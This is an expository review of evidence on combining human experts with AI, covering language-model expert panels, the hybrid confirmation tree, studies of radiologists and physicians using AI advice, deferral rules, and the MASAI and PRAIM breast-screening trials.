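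With three similar models, the weights barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions (94.0%, against 93.9% with equal weights). With seven models of mixed quality, the weights raised accuracy from 92.1% to 94.3%, while the best single model got 93.5%. On the harder MMLU-Pro, they raised accuracy from 83.8% to 87.8%, but the best single model got 88.0%. Weighting models by their record thus limited the effect of the weaker ones, but it did not reliably beat the simpler policy of using only the best model.

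### Language models on expert panels

Researchers have also run elicitation exercises with language models instead of people. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used the Delphi method, in which panellists give estimates, read an anonymous summary of the panel's answers and then revise their estimates. Each panel consisted of five copies of one model, each told to play a different expert.

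Where the true answers were known, the central estimates were good but the ranges were much worse. Lorenz and Fritz asked panels of models to estimate the success rates of AI agents on computer-security tasks, given the results of other agents. The panels of two leading models were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, but the ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also found that models gave severely overconfident ranges, and that more reasoning did not consistently help. In that study, conformal prediction improved the ranges by adjusting their width according to the errors on earlier questions with known answers.

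Ranges that are too narrow are a serious defect under Cooke's rules. If a model's 90% ranges contain the true answer only 60% of the time, the model may get almost no weight, like the expert who scored 0.006. It could still be useful to an analyst who wants only a best estimate.

Many risk questions have no known answer, so researchers compare the models' estimates with those of human panels. In one exercise on how much language models would help people develop malware, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by 5.0 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that simulated experts' estimates of probabilities in a model of ransomware attacks were, on average, within 6% of human experts' estimates.

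Agreement between models and human experts is weaker evidence than accuracy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, points out that groups of human experts diverge on these questions, so even the human baseline is uncertain. The models also agree with people less when forecasting further ahead or estimating open-ended counts. Lorenz and Fritz used models to repeat a study in which experts had estimated the effect of melting ice sheets on sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, the models' median estimate was about 65 mm, compared with 120 mm for the experts.

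A panel of simulated experts can also agree more closely than the evidence warrants. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, and the same persona on different models by 4.8. After the panel had read the summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* reports a more extreme case from pathology. Its 24 human experts reached agreement on 141 of 180 questions. Five prompts to one model, Llama 3, with its randomness set to zero, produced agreement on all 180, including the 39 on which the experts had not agreed. Five personas on one model should therefore count as one member of a panel, and their agreement is no reason to narrow the range.

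A simulated panel is useful for checking the questions because it is easier to rerun than a human panel. In the ransomware study, the briefing gave the share of victims who pay and the amount they pay. When asked about the amount, most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures to get a starting point. Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning and found that the question was ambiguous. They reworded it and got estimates much closer to the human ones.

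*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends mixing people and models on one panel. Its evidence is that 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini were better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus on questions the researchers had selected. The mixed panel was only a proposal.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

The hybrid confirmation tree needs only yes-or-no answers, whereas classical weights need a test and even a simple average needs probabilities. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person, who has seen neither answer, decides.

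*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. It used 10 existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying lesions seen in colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.73 to 5.27.

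The pooled figure depends heavily on the rearrest task, which supplied 1,983 of the 3,220 cases. The participants in that task were laypeople recruited online, and the gain was 5.8 points. The unweighted average of the ten gains is 3.4 points. For experts classifying colonoscopy lesions, the gain was 2.2 points.

Berger and colleagues simulated the tree by taking judgements that people had made without AI and pairing them in every possible way, so nobody worked in a real one. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, which could change how she reads the case. The tree also uses more labour than AI advice does, because a second person had to decide in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of its advantage may come from having that second person, and the comparison did not include AI advice followed by a second opinion.

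If the errors are independent and both people have the same accuracy $p_H$, the tree's accuracy is

$$p_Hp_A+p_H(1-p_A)\,p_H+(1-p_H)\,p_A\,p_H$$

Here $p_A$ is the AI's accuracy. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. With $p_H=0.80$ and $p_A=0.85$, the terms are 0.680, 0.096 and 0.136, so the tree is right 91.2% of the time. It needs a second person in 29% of cases.

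Real tie-breakers were right less often than the 80% the formula assumes. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of cases. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, they rejected the AI's answer in only 47%. Cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. With these rates, the last two terms become 0.056 and 0.121, and accuracy falls to about 86%.

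For advice, the corresponding formula is

$$p_Hp_A+p_H(1-p_A)(1-f)+(1-p_H)\,p_A\,h$$

where $h$ is the share of correct advice that people adopt when they had first disagreed with it, and $f$ is the share of wrong advice that they adopt. Berger and colleagues found that people adopted 34% of the correct advice and rejected 80% of the wrong advice. This gives an accuracy of about 83%, less than the 85% of the AI alone. The tree's lead over advice is thus about two points in this example, and the lead over the AI less than one. If people adopted 48% of correct advice instead of 34% and still rejected wrong advice as often, advice would draw level with the tree.

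Explanations did not close the gap in most cases. Four of the datasets included a total of 16 versions in which the AI explained its answer, and the tree was more accurate in 11. It did worse in three, all from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right only 51% of the time on their own in that task, so they were of little use as tie-breakers. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, people did worse in the tree than with advice if the tie-breaker was among the least accurate third. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the tie-breaking role to senior staff, who would see only the disputed cases.

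### When the AI's mistakes are the costly ones

The tree gains accuracy by accepting more of the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Across the ten datasets, it was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. This overall gain is enough if all errors are equally serious, but a hospital or a court may care most about the cases in which the AI is wrong.

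The table applies the observed rates to 1,000 cases with the same accuracies as before. The last column gives an error ten times the weight if the AI was wrong about the case.

| Who decides | Errors where the AI is wrong | Errors where the AI is right | All errors | Cost at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 30 | 170 | 200 | 470 |
| One person with AI advice | 54 | 112 | 166 | 652 |
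| Hybrid confirmation tree | 94 | 49 | 143 | 985 |
| AI alone | 150 | 0 | 150 | 1,500 |

The tree has the fewest errors, but at 10 to 1 it costs about 50% more than advice, and the person without AI is cheapest of all. Advice overtakes the tree once an error of the first kind costs more than about 1.6 times as much as one of the second. (The figures for the person alone are probably too favourable, since they assume that people do equally well on the cases that defeat the AI.)

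The harms would divide in this way if, for example, the AI's mistakes were all missed cancers and the person's other mistakes were all false alarms. If the AI erred only by raising false alarms, treating missed cancers as much more harmful would favour the tree even more. So it matters which errors a particular AI makes. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, the tree caught a larger share of the true positives than advice did in all ten datasets, but it cleared a larger share of the true negatives in only half. This is reassuring where a miss is the more serious error, but less so for a parole board, where a false positive keeps someone in prison who would not have reoffended.

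An organisation can trade misses against false alarms by moving the AI's cut-off. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested this on six datasets in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. If the cut-off is so low that the AI flags every case, a flag from either person is enough for a positive decision, so a case is missed only if both people overlook it. If the cut-off is so high that the AI flags none, a positive decision requires a flag from both people. With the cut-off set for the highest accuracy, the tree beat a majority vote of three people in every dataset, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. The AI alone was still more accurate than the tree in all six.

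The lowest cut-off also creates a lot of work when the condition is rare, because the second person must look at every case the first one clears. In breast screening, that is about 95% of the women.

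## What experts do with AI advice

In most workplaces, one expert sees the AI's output and then decides, without using a formula to combine the two judgements. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems tested, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

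Hedges' $g$ allows results from different tasks to be compared. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with a $g$ of 0.64. If scores are normally distributed, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. The 0.64 may be too high, because journals seem to have favoured experiments in which AI helped. On average, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

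| Experiments | People with AI, against the better of the two alone ($g$) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose among fixed options, such as whether to recall a woman. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from creation tasks, so the gain in those tasks is uncertain, although it differs significantly from the loss in decision tasks.

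The last two rows show the largest contrast. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was 73% accurate both at classifying pictures of birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. On the reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI. Part of the contrast is simple arithmetic, because someone who accepts half of a stronger AI's advice, and does so no more often when it is right than when it is wrong, will end up halfway between their own accuracy and the AI's.

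The search ended about seven months after ChatGPT's release, so the results mostly concern earlier kinds of AI. If the pattern in the last two rows still holds, a stronger AI will help people more, but people using it will fall further short of how well the AI performs alone.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. They count the 74 papers as studies, while Vaccaro and colleagues count the 106 experiments reported in them. Many of the experiments had several conditions, so together they produced 370 effect sizes.

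A typical participant judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, where participants saw the correct answer after each case. The effect size ($g$) for the human and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone, was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without. The estimated difference was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with $g$ at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. However, the 0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero.

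None of the 74 papers compared people who received feedback with similar people who did not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, for example by using an AI whose mistakes were easier to recognise. Berger and colleagues added to their analysis, one at a time, the characteristics that Vaccaro's team had recorded, and the direction of the result did not change. This makes the link more credible, but it cannot rule out a difference that nobody recorded, or several differences acting together. An experiment that assigned feedback at random would show whether feedback itself caused the result.

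Hullman and colleagues object to the way such experiments are interpreted. They argue that if participants lack the information that even a perfectly rational person would need to judge when to follow the AI, misjudging it is not evidence of bias.

### Why AI advice did not help radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from the records of 324 patients, a task close to their normal work. The main analysis covers two kinds of abnormality, one in the lungs and one in the area around the heart. For each, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

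All the radiologists saw the X-ray, but the experimenters varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so the experimenters compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The results held under several other ways of determining the correct answers.

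The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical combination of its probabilities with theirs would have been more accurate than 86%. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between their own estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. On average, though, their estimates came no closer to the answer key, and they took 4% longer, or about seven seconds per patient. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced the distance between their estimates and the answer key by 4.0%.

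The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. The AI's advice helped when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the scale. It also helped when radiologists had been unsure, but did harm when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds:

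$$\log(\text{final odds})=b\,\log(\text{AI's likelihood ratio})+d\,\log(\text{own odds})$$

A radiologist who used the AI perfectly would have $b=d=1$ and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. In the version that fitted best, $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also neglected correlation by treating all of the AI's evidence as new, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, also found automation neglect.

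The earlier patient with a 10% chance of disease shows how the two mistakes interact. The expert's examination has raised the probability to 40%, and the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 6. With the radiologists' values of $b$ and $d$, the expert's final odds are $(6/9)^{0.88}\times 6^{0.26}$, about 1.1, a probability of 53%. The expert has overreacted if the AI relied on the same shadow as the expert, because the probability should have stayed at 40%. If the AI relied on a separate blood test, the probability should have risen to 80%, and the expert has underreacted.

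Giving the AI too little weight does no harm on its own, because the expert still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and the expert's own can move the expert in the wrong direction. If 10% of patients have a disease, an AI probability of 30% looks like evidence for it. But if a radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow, and an AI that analysed the same shadow gives only 30%, the radiologist may have reason to doubt that the disease is present. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' average estimates, whereas correct use would have lowered them.

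Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The radiologists had also watched a video about the AI, studied its output on 50 example patients and answered questions about how it worked. Even so, only 48% did better with the AI. Experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit. According to Agarwal and colleagues, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found larger gains among radiologists who had a realistic view of their own accuracy.

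### Physicians using language models

A language model gives its advice in fluent prose, which may make errors harder to notice. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when such advice is wrong. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some that contained serious errors inserted by the researchers.

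Physicians scored lower when the AI's advice contained errors, even though they had 20 hours of training and were completely free to ignore the AI. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases. It gives average scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and reports that accuracy in naming the most likely diagnosis fell by 18.3 percentage points. It puts the difference in the overall score at 14 points rather than 11.6, presumably after statistical adjustment. If the whole 11.6-point gap arose in the three flawed cases, scores in those cases were about 23 points lower on average.

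Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Other evidence suggests it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

When researchers do not alter the AI's advice, the benefit varies greatly with who receives it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those who could use a language model named the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

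Qualified doctors gained much less in an earlier trial. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians a set of complex written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use conventional reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was two points, with an interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 519 seconds per case and the others 565, a difference that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports as not significant.

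The doctors therefore had a tool that could have raised their scores by well over ten points, but it made almost no difference. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct advice that contradicted those ideas, but the trial did not test these explanations. The result also depends on the task. In a later trial about treatment decisions, summarised in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, a language model significantly improved doctors' performance, although they still did no better than the model alone.

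Most of these trials used written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. This favours the AI because someone has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and typed them out, so the physician has no information beyond what the AI is given. A score of 92% on such cases is weak evidence of how well the model would do with a patient who has not yet mentioned the important symptom.

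### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

A doctor who accepts a wrong answer from an AI against other evidence shows automation bias. *Black Box Warning* cites a case from ordinary practice in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. The physicians who may have dismissed GPT-4's correct suggestions would be an example of algorithm aversion.

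The same person can trust an AI too much in some cases and too little in others. In the data behind the hybrid confirmation tree, people who disagreed with the AI adopted 34% of its correct advice and 20% of its wrong advice. Suppose a doctor with these rates disagrees with an AI about 100 patients, and the AI is right about 60 of them. She accepts correct advice for 20 patients and rightly keeps her own answer for 32, so she is right about 52. For the other 48, she rejects correct advice 40 times and accepts wrong advice eight times.

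Telling her to trust the AI more would lead her to reject less good advice but accept more bad advice. If she becomes 20 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, she will be correct for 56 patients, but she will give up 16 of her own correct answers instead of eight. If the AI had been right about only 40 of the 100 patients, the same change would have reduced her correct answers from about 62 to 58. She can reduce both errors at once only by getting better at telling good advice from bad.

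We can't tell from agreement rates alone whether experts are still checking an AI's advice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. Rejections may have fallen because the radiologists learned how good the AI was, or because they stopped checking it.

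### Explanations, confidence, first judgements and feedback

Explanations are the most popular remedy, on the theory that a doctor who sees the AI's reasons can spot the bad ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people did with AI. Their effect sizes cover measures such as accuracy and quality but not the time spent reading the explanations, and the team urges researchers to report time as well. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations sometimes increased trust in incorrect recommendations.

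The format of an AI's explanation seems to matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* gave physicians GPT-4's help with published medical image cases and varied the format of its explanations. The main findings come from comparing these formats with one another, and the paper attributes the differences it found to the format. Hospitals therefore have reason to test the particular explanation they plan to use, since evidence about explanations in general may not apply to it.

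Stated confidence could help by showing people how accurate the AI is overall or how sure it is about the present case. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested both on laypeople who had to decide whether two photographs showed the same face. In the first test, they told 94 students that the AI was 95% accurate, that it was 70% accurate, or nothing about its accuracy, which was always about 93%. The students' own accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions, and when the AI was wrong, they did worse than without it. In another test, with 75 people, adding a score for how similar the faces were raised accuracy by 1.13%, entirely through cases in which the AI was right.

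The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment also saw the AI's confidence, because its output was a probability. They did worse with the AI than without it when that probability was near the middle of the scale, where seeing that the AI was uncertain should have protected them. They spent the seven extra seconds per patient reading and weighing these numbers.

Having experts record a judgement before they see the AI's answer should stop the AI from shaping how they see the case, but it does not seem to prevent the two updating mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues estimated those mistakes partly from 35 radiologists who, in one part of the same experiment, assessed 50 patients without AI and then again with it. Answering first may even make people defend their answer. In the seven studies analysed by Campagner and colleagues, all the clinicians answered before seeing the AI, and most of those who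 were wrong at first kept their answer when the AI's advice was correct. Neither set of data measures the effect of answering first, which would require a comparison with people who saw the AI's answer immediately.

A full separate reading also takes time. The 35 radiologists averaged 155 seconds per reading, so reading every X-ray twice would roughly double the work. But it would give the hospital the record of unaided opinions it needs to combine the two judgements well.

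Outcome feedback has the most promising results, but it can also mislead. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people first matched faces with an AI that was always right, and received feedback on their performance. They came to rely on the AI more, and then made more mistakes when it began to err. Feedback can teach people when to trust an AI only if they see it fail. Berger and colleagues examined three datasets with results for each case and found that people learned to follow an AI that outperformed them, but only where the task offered signs of when the AI was right.

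In breast screening or parole, experts may not learn the right answer for years, if ever. Old cases with known outcomes could provide faster feedback. For instance, the 50 example patients in Agarwal's training could each have come with the expert panel's diagnosis. A randomised trial could test whether radiologists trained this way use the AI better on new patients.

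## Dividing cases between AI and experts

An expert who sees an AI's output on every case has to judge each time how far to trust it, and many experts do this badly. An organisation can avoid some of these judgements by deciding in advance which cases the AI settles and which go to a person, which researchers call deferral. The same reasoning applies when people see every case but can study only some closely, as when a clinic has enough radiologists to read only some mammograms twice.

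### The deferral rule

For a case $x$, let $L_{AI}(x)$ be the expected loss if the AI decides, $L_H(x)$ the expected loss if the expert decides, and $c(x)$ the cost of the expert's time. The AI should pass the case to the expert when

$$L_{AI}(x)>L_H(x)+c(x)$$

Suppose an error causes a loss of 100 units and an expert review adds a loss of 3. If the AI has a 10% chance of being wrong, leaving the case with it gives an expected loss of 10. Sending the case to an expert with a 4% chance of error gives an expected loss of 7 (4 from possible errors plus 3 from the review), so the case should go to the expert. If the expert's chance of error is 8%, the expected loss is 11, and the case should stay with the AI even though the expert is more accurate.

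Rejection learning, an older method, sends the expert every case in which the AI's confidence falls below a fixed level, regardless of how well the expert would do on it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, showed that this is equivalent to the deferral rule if the expert's expected loss is the same on every case. They describe an AI that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on the unpigmented kind. Rejection learning would send those patients to a doctor, even if the doctor is worse at recognising unpigmented melanoma and the patients would be better off with the AI's uncertain answer. The AI should also keep more of a group's cases if the doctor's decisions are more biased against that group than the AI's are.

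### Learning the rule from past decisions

Nobody knows the two expected losses for a new case, so a program has to estimate them from old ones. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use three items for each past case: the data the AI would see, the right answer $y$, and the expert's decision $m$. They give the AI one more possible output besides the usual answers, which is "defer". If $q$ is the probability the AI assigns to an output, training minimises the average of

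$$-\log q_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{defer}$$

The first term rewards the AI for favouring the right answer. The second rewards it for deferring, but only when the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, "defer" becomes the largest output when the expert is more likely to be right than the AI's best answer. If the AI's best answer has an 80% chance of being right and the expert is right 82% of the time on such cases, the two outputs settle at 0.80/1.82 and 0.82/1.82, or about 0.44 and 0.45, and the AI defers.

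A simpler method is to train the AI by itself, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and give each case to whichever seems more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the AI is too limited to learn every kind of case. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and a simple model can learn the smaller group but not both. If the model is trained alone, it compromises between the groups and does badly on both, whereas training it together with the deferral rule lets it learn the smaller group and pass the rest to the expert. However, an AI trained this way may do badly on the cases it has learned to pass on, which matters if the expert is unavailable. Madras and colleagues suggest a training method that keeps the AI's own answers useful.

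The experts' decisions are the hardest data to obtain. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers because real data were difficult to get and evaluate, and Mozannar and Sontag used artificial experts for their test on chest X-rays. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) needs only one expert's decision per case. It fits a single model of the whole team to predict whether a given person would decide a given case correctly, then assigns cases to maximise the expected number of correct decisions within each person's capacity. None of these methods supplies the right answer when it is missing, such as whether a prisoner denied parole would have reoffended.

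### Which cases to review first

There are often more cases worth reviewing than experts can review. The gain from reviewing a case is the harm an error would do, multiplied by how much the expert lowers the chance of error.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of error | 20% | 2% |
| Expert's chance of error | 18% | 0.5% |
| Harm if the decision is wrong | 1 | 10 |
| Gain from review | 0.02 | 0.15 |

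The expert should review case B before case A unless B takes more than 7.5 times as long, because reviewing B prevents 7.5 times as much expected harm. A queue sorted by the AI's uncertainty would put A first, since the AI is ten times as likely to be wrong about it, but the expert can do little for A and a mistake there would do little harm. An organisation with a fixed number of expert hours can sort its cases by expected harm prevented per hour of review and work down the list until the hours run out.

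A review also has to be able to change the decision. When a scarce resource should go to the people at highest risk, *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) recommends giving it directly to those with the highest scores and having humans check the uncertain candidates near the cut-off. Each additional check is worth less than the one before, which favours checking only some people. The method makes sense only if a check costs less than the resource and the score leaves real doubt about people near the cut-off.

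In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tried sorting by gain on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to look for eye damage caused by diabetes. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the AI about 4%, but the doctors were less likely than the AI to err on about 5% of the images. The researchers trained one extra model to predict the doctors' errors and another to predict the AI's. They gave the AI the images on which it had the largest advantage and spent the doctors' time on the others. If the AI takes half of the images, for example, two doctors can grade each remaining one without increasing the doctors' total work. The best division lowered the error rate to about 3.5%.

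Sorting by the AI's uncertainty alone also beat both the doctors and the AI working alone, though by a smaller margin. Uncertainty is therefore a usable way to divide cases when all errors are equally serious and nothing better is available. Raghu and colleagues also identified sets of images on which the AI made no errors, covering 44% of the images when they sorted by predicted gain and 35% when they sorted by uncertainty. They set each cut-off by checking the AI's answers against the correct ones, so a hospital could not count on the same cut-off giving zero errors on its next patients.

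An organisation without good estimates of these errors can improve its estimates as it works. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) simulated a method that learns where the AI is hardest to correct and directs human labels there. The method needed 18% to 23% fewer labels than an even allocation to reach the same accuracy. The task was statistical estimation, which tolerates errors better than decisions about individual patients do.

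### The MASAI trial

MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, used AI risk scores to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). In the intervention group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score throughout. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unmarked and then looked at the regions the AI had marked. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

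Risk is a reasonable proxy for the gain from a second reading, since a second reader can find a cancer only where there is one. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the 7.2% with a score of 10 accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found, or one cancer for every 14 women with that score. Among women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists read about 5,000 mammograms for each cancer they found. These figures may overstate the AI's accuracy slightly, because radiologists who know that a score is low may search less carefully.

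Gommers and colleagues published the final results in the *Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, about 53,000 to each group. The table combines the rates they reported with the cancer counts from Lund University and from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
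|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The reading workload fell by 44%. This figure counts readings rather than hours, which the researchers did not measure.

The trial mainly aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading was not worse than standard reading by more than a margin fixed in advance. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, weighing missed cancers against the saving in work. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end, which would mean about 17 more interval cancers among 53,000 women, is just inside the margin, so the trial succeeded. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although many reports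 of the 12% figure imply that it did.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant ($p=0.031$), but most of it comes from extra detections at screening rather than from fewer missed cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. If its interval cancers had stayed at 93, its sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%, about two-thirds of the improvement. Unless the AI group had more cancers by chance, most of the extra ones would not have surfaced within the follow-up period. Some may be dangerous cancers caught early enough to help, and others might never have caused harm. In the first 80,000 women, just over half of the extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Later screening rounds should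 help to show how many of the extra detections mattered.

A radiologist still read every image in the MASAI trial, so it provides evidence about removing the second reader from low-score mammograms but doesn't show what would happen without the first. Gommers told The ASCO Post, in *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. Because the trial changed several things at once, it also can't separate the effect of dividing the readings from the effect of showing radiologists the scores and marks. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced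 radiologists.

Other ways of dividing the work have also done well. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, an AI replaced one of the two radiologists for every mammogram. Cancer detection was 4% higher than with two radiologists, with an interval from 0% to 9%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, advises against averaging this result with MASAI's because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

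### The PRAIM study

The PRAIM study tested a looser arrangement in Germany, where two radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI tagged about 57% of the mammograms as normal and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the software highlighted the suspicious region and prompted a second look. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

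The tags also changed how radiologists spent their time. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal, 30 seconds on those with no tag and 99 seconds on those in the safety net.

After statistical adjustment, the clinics found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). With AI, they recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

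The women were not randomly assigned to these groups. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the AI's viewing software. Radiologists could choose the software for each mammogram after seeing the AI's tag in their worklist. Some read all the normal-tagged mammograms with the AI software and then switched to their usual program, partly because the AI software at first lacked a useful zoom function. The group without AI therefore received more of the suspicious cases.

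When the researchers learned of this, they changed their analysis plan to weight the women so that the two groups matched on the AI's tag and on which radiologists had read the images. Without this weighting, detection was only about 8% higher with AI, and recalls were 16% higher instead of slightly lower.

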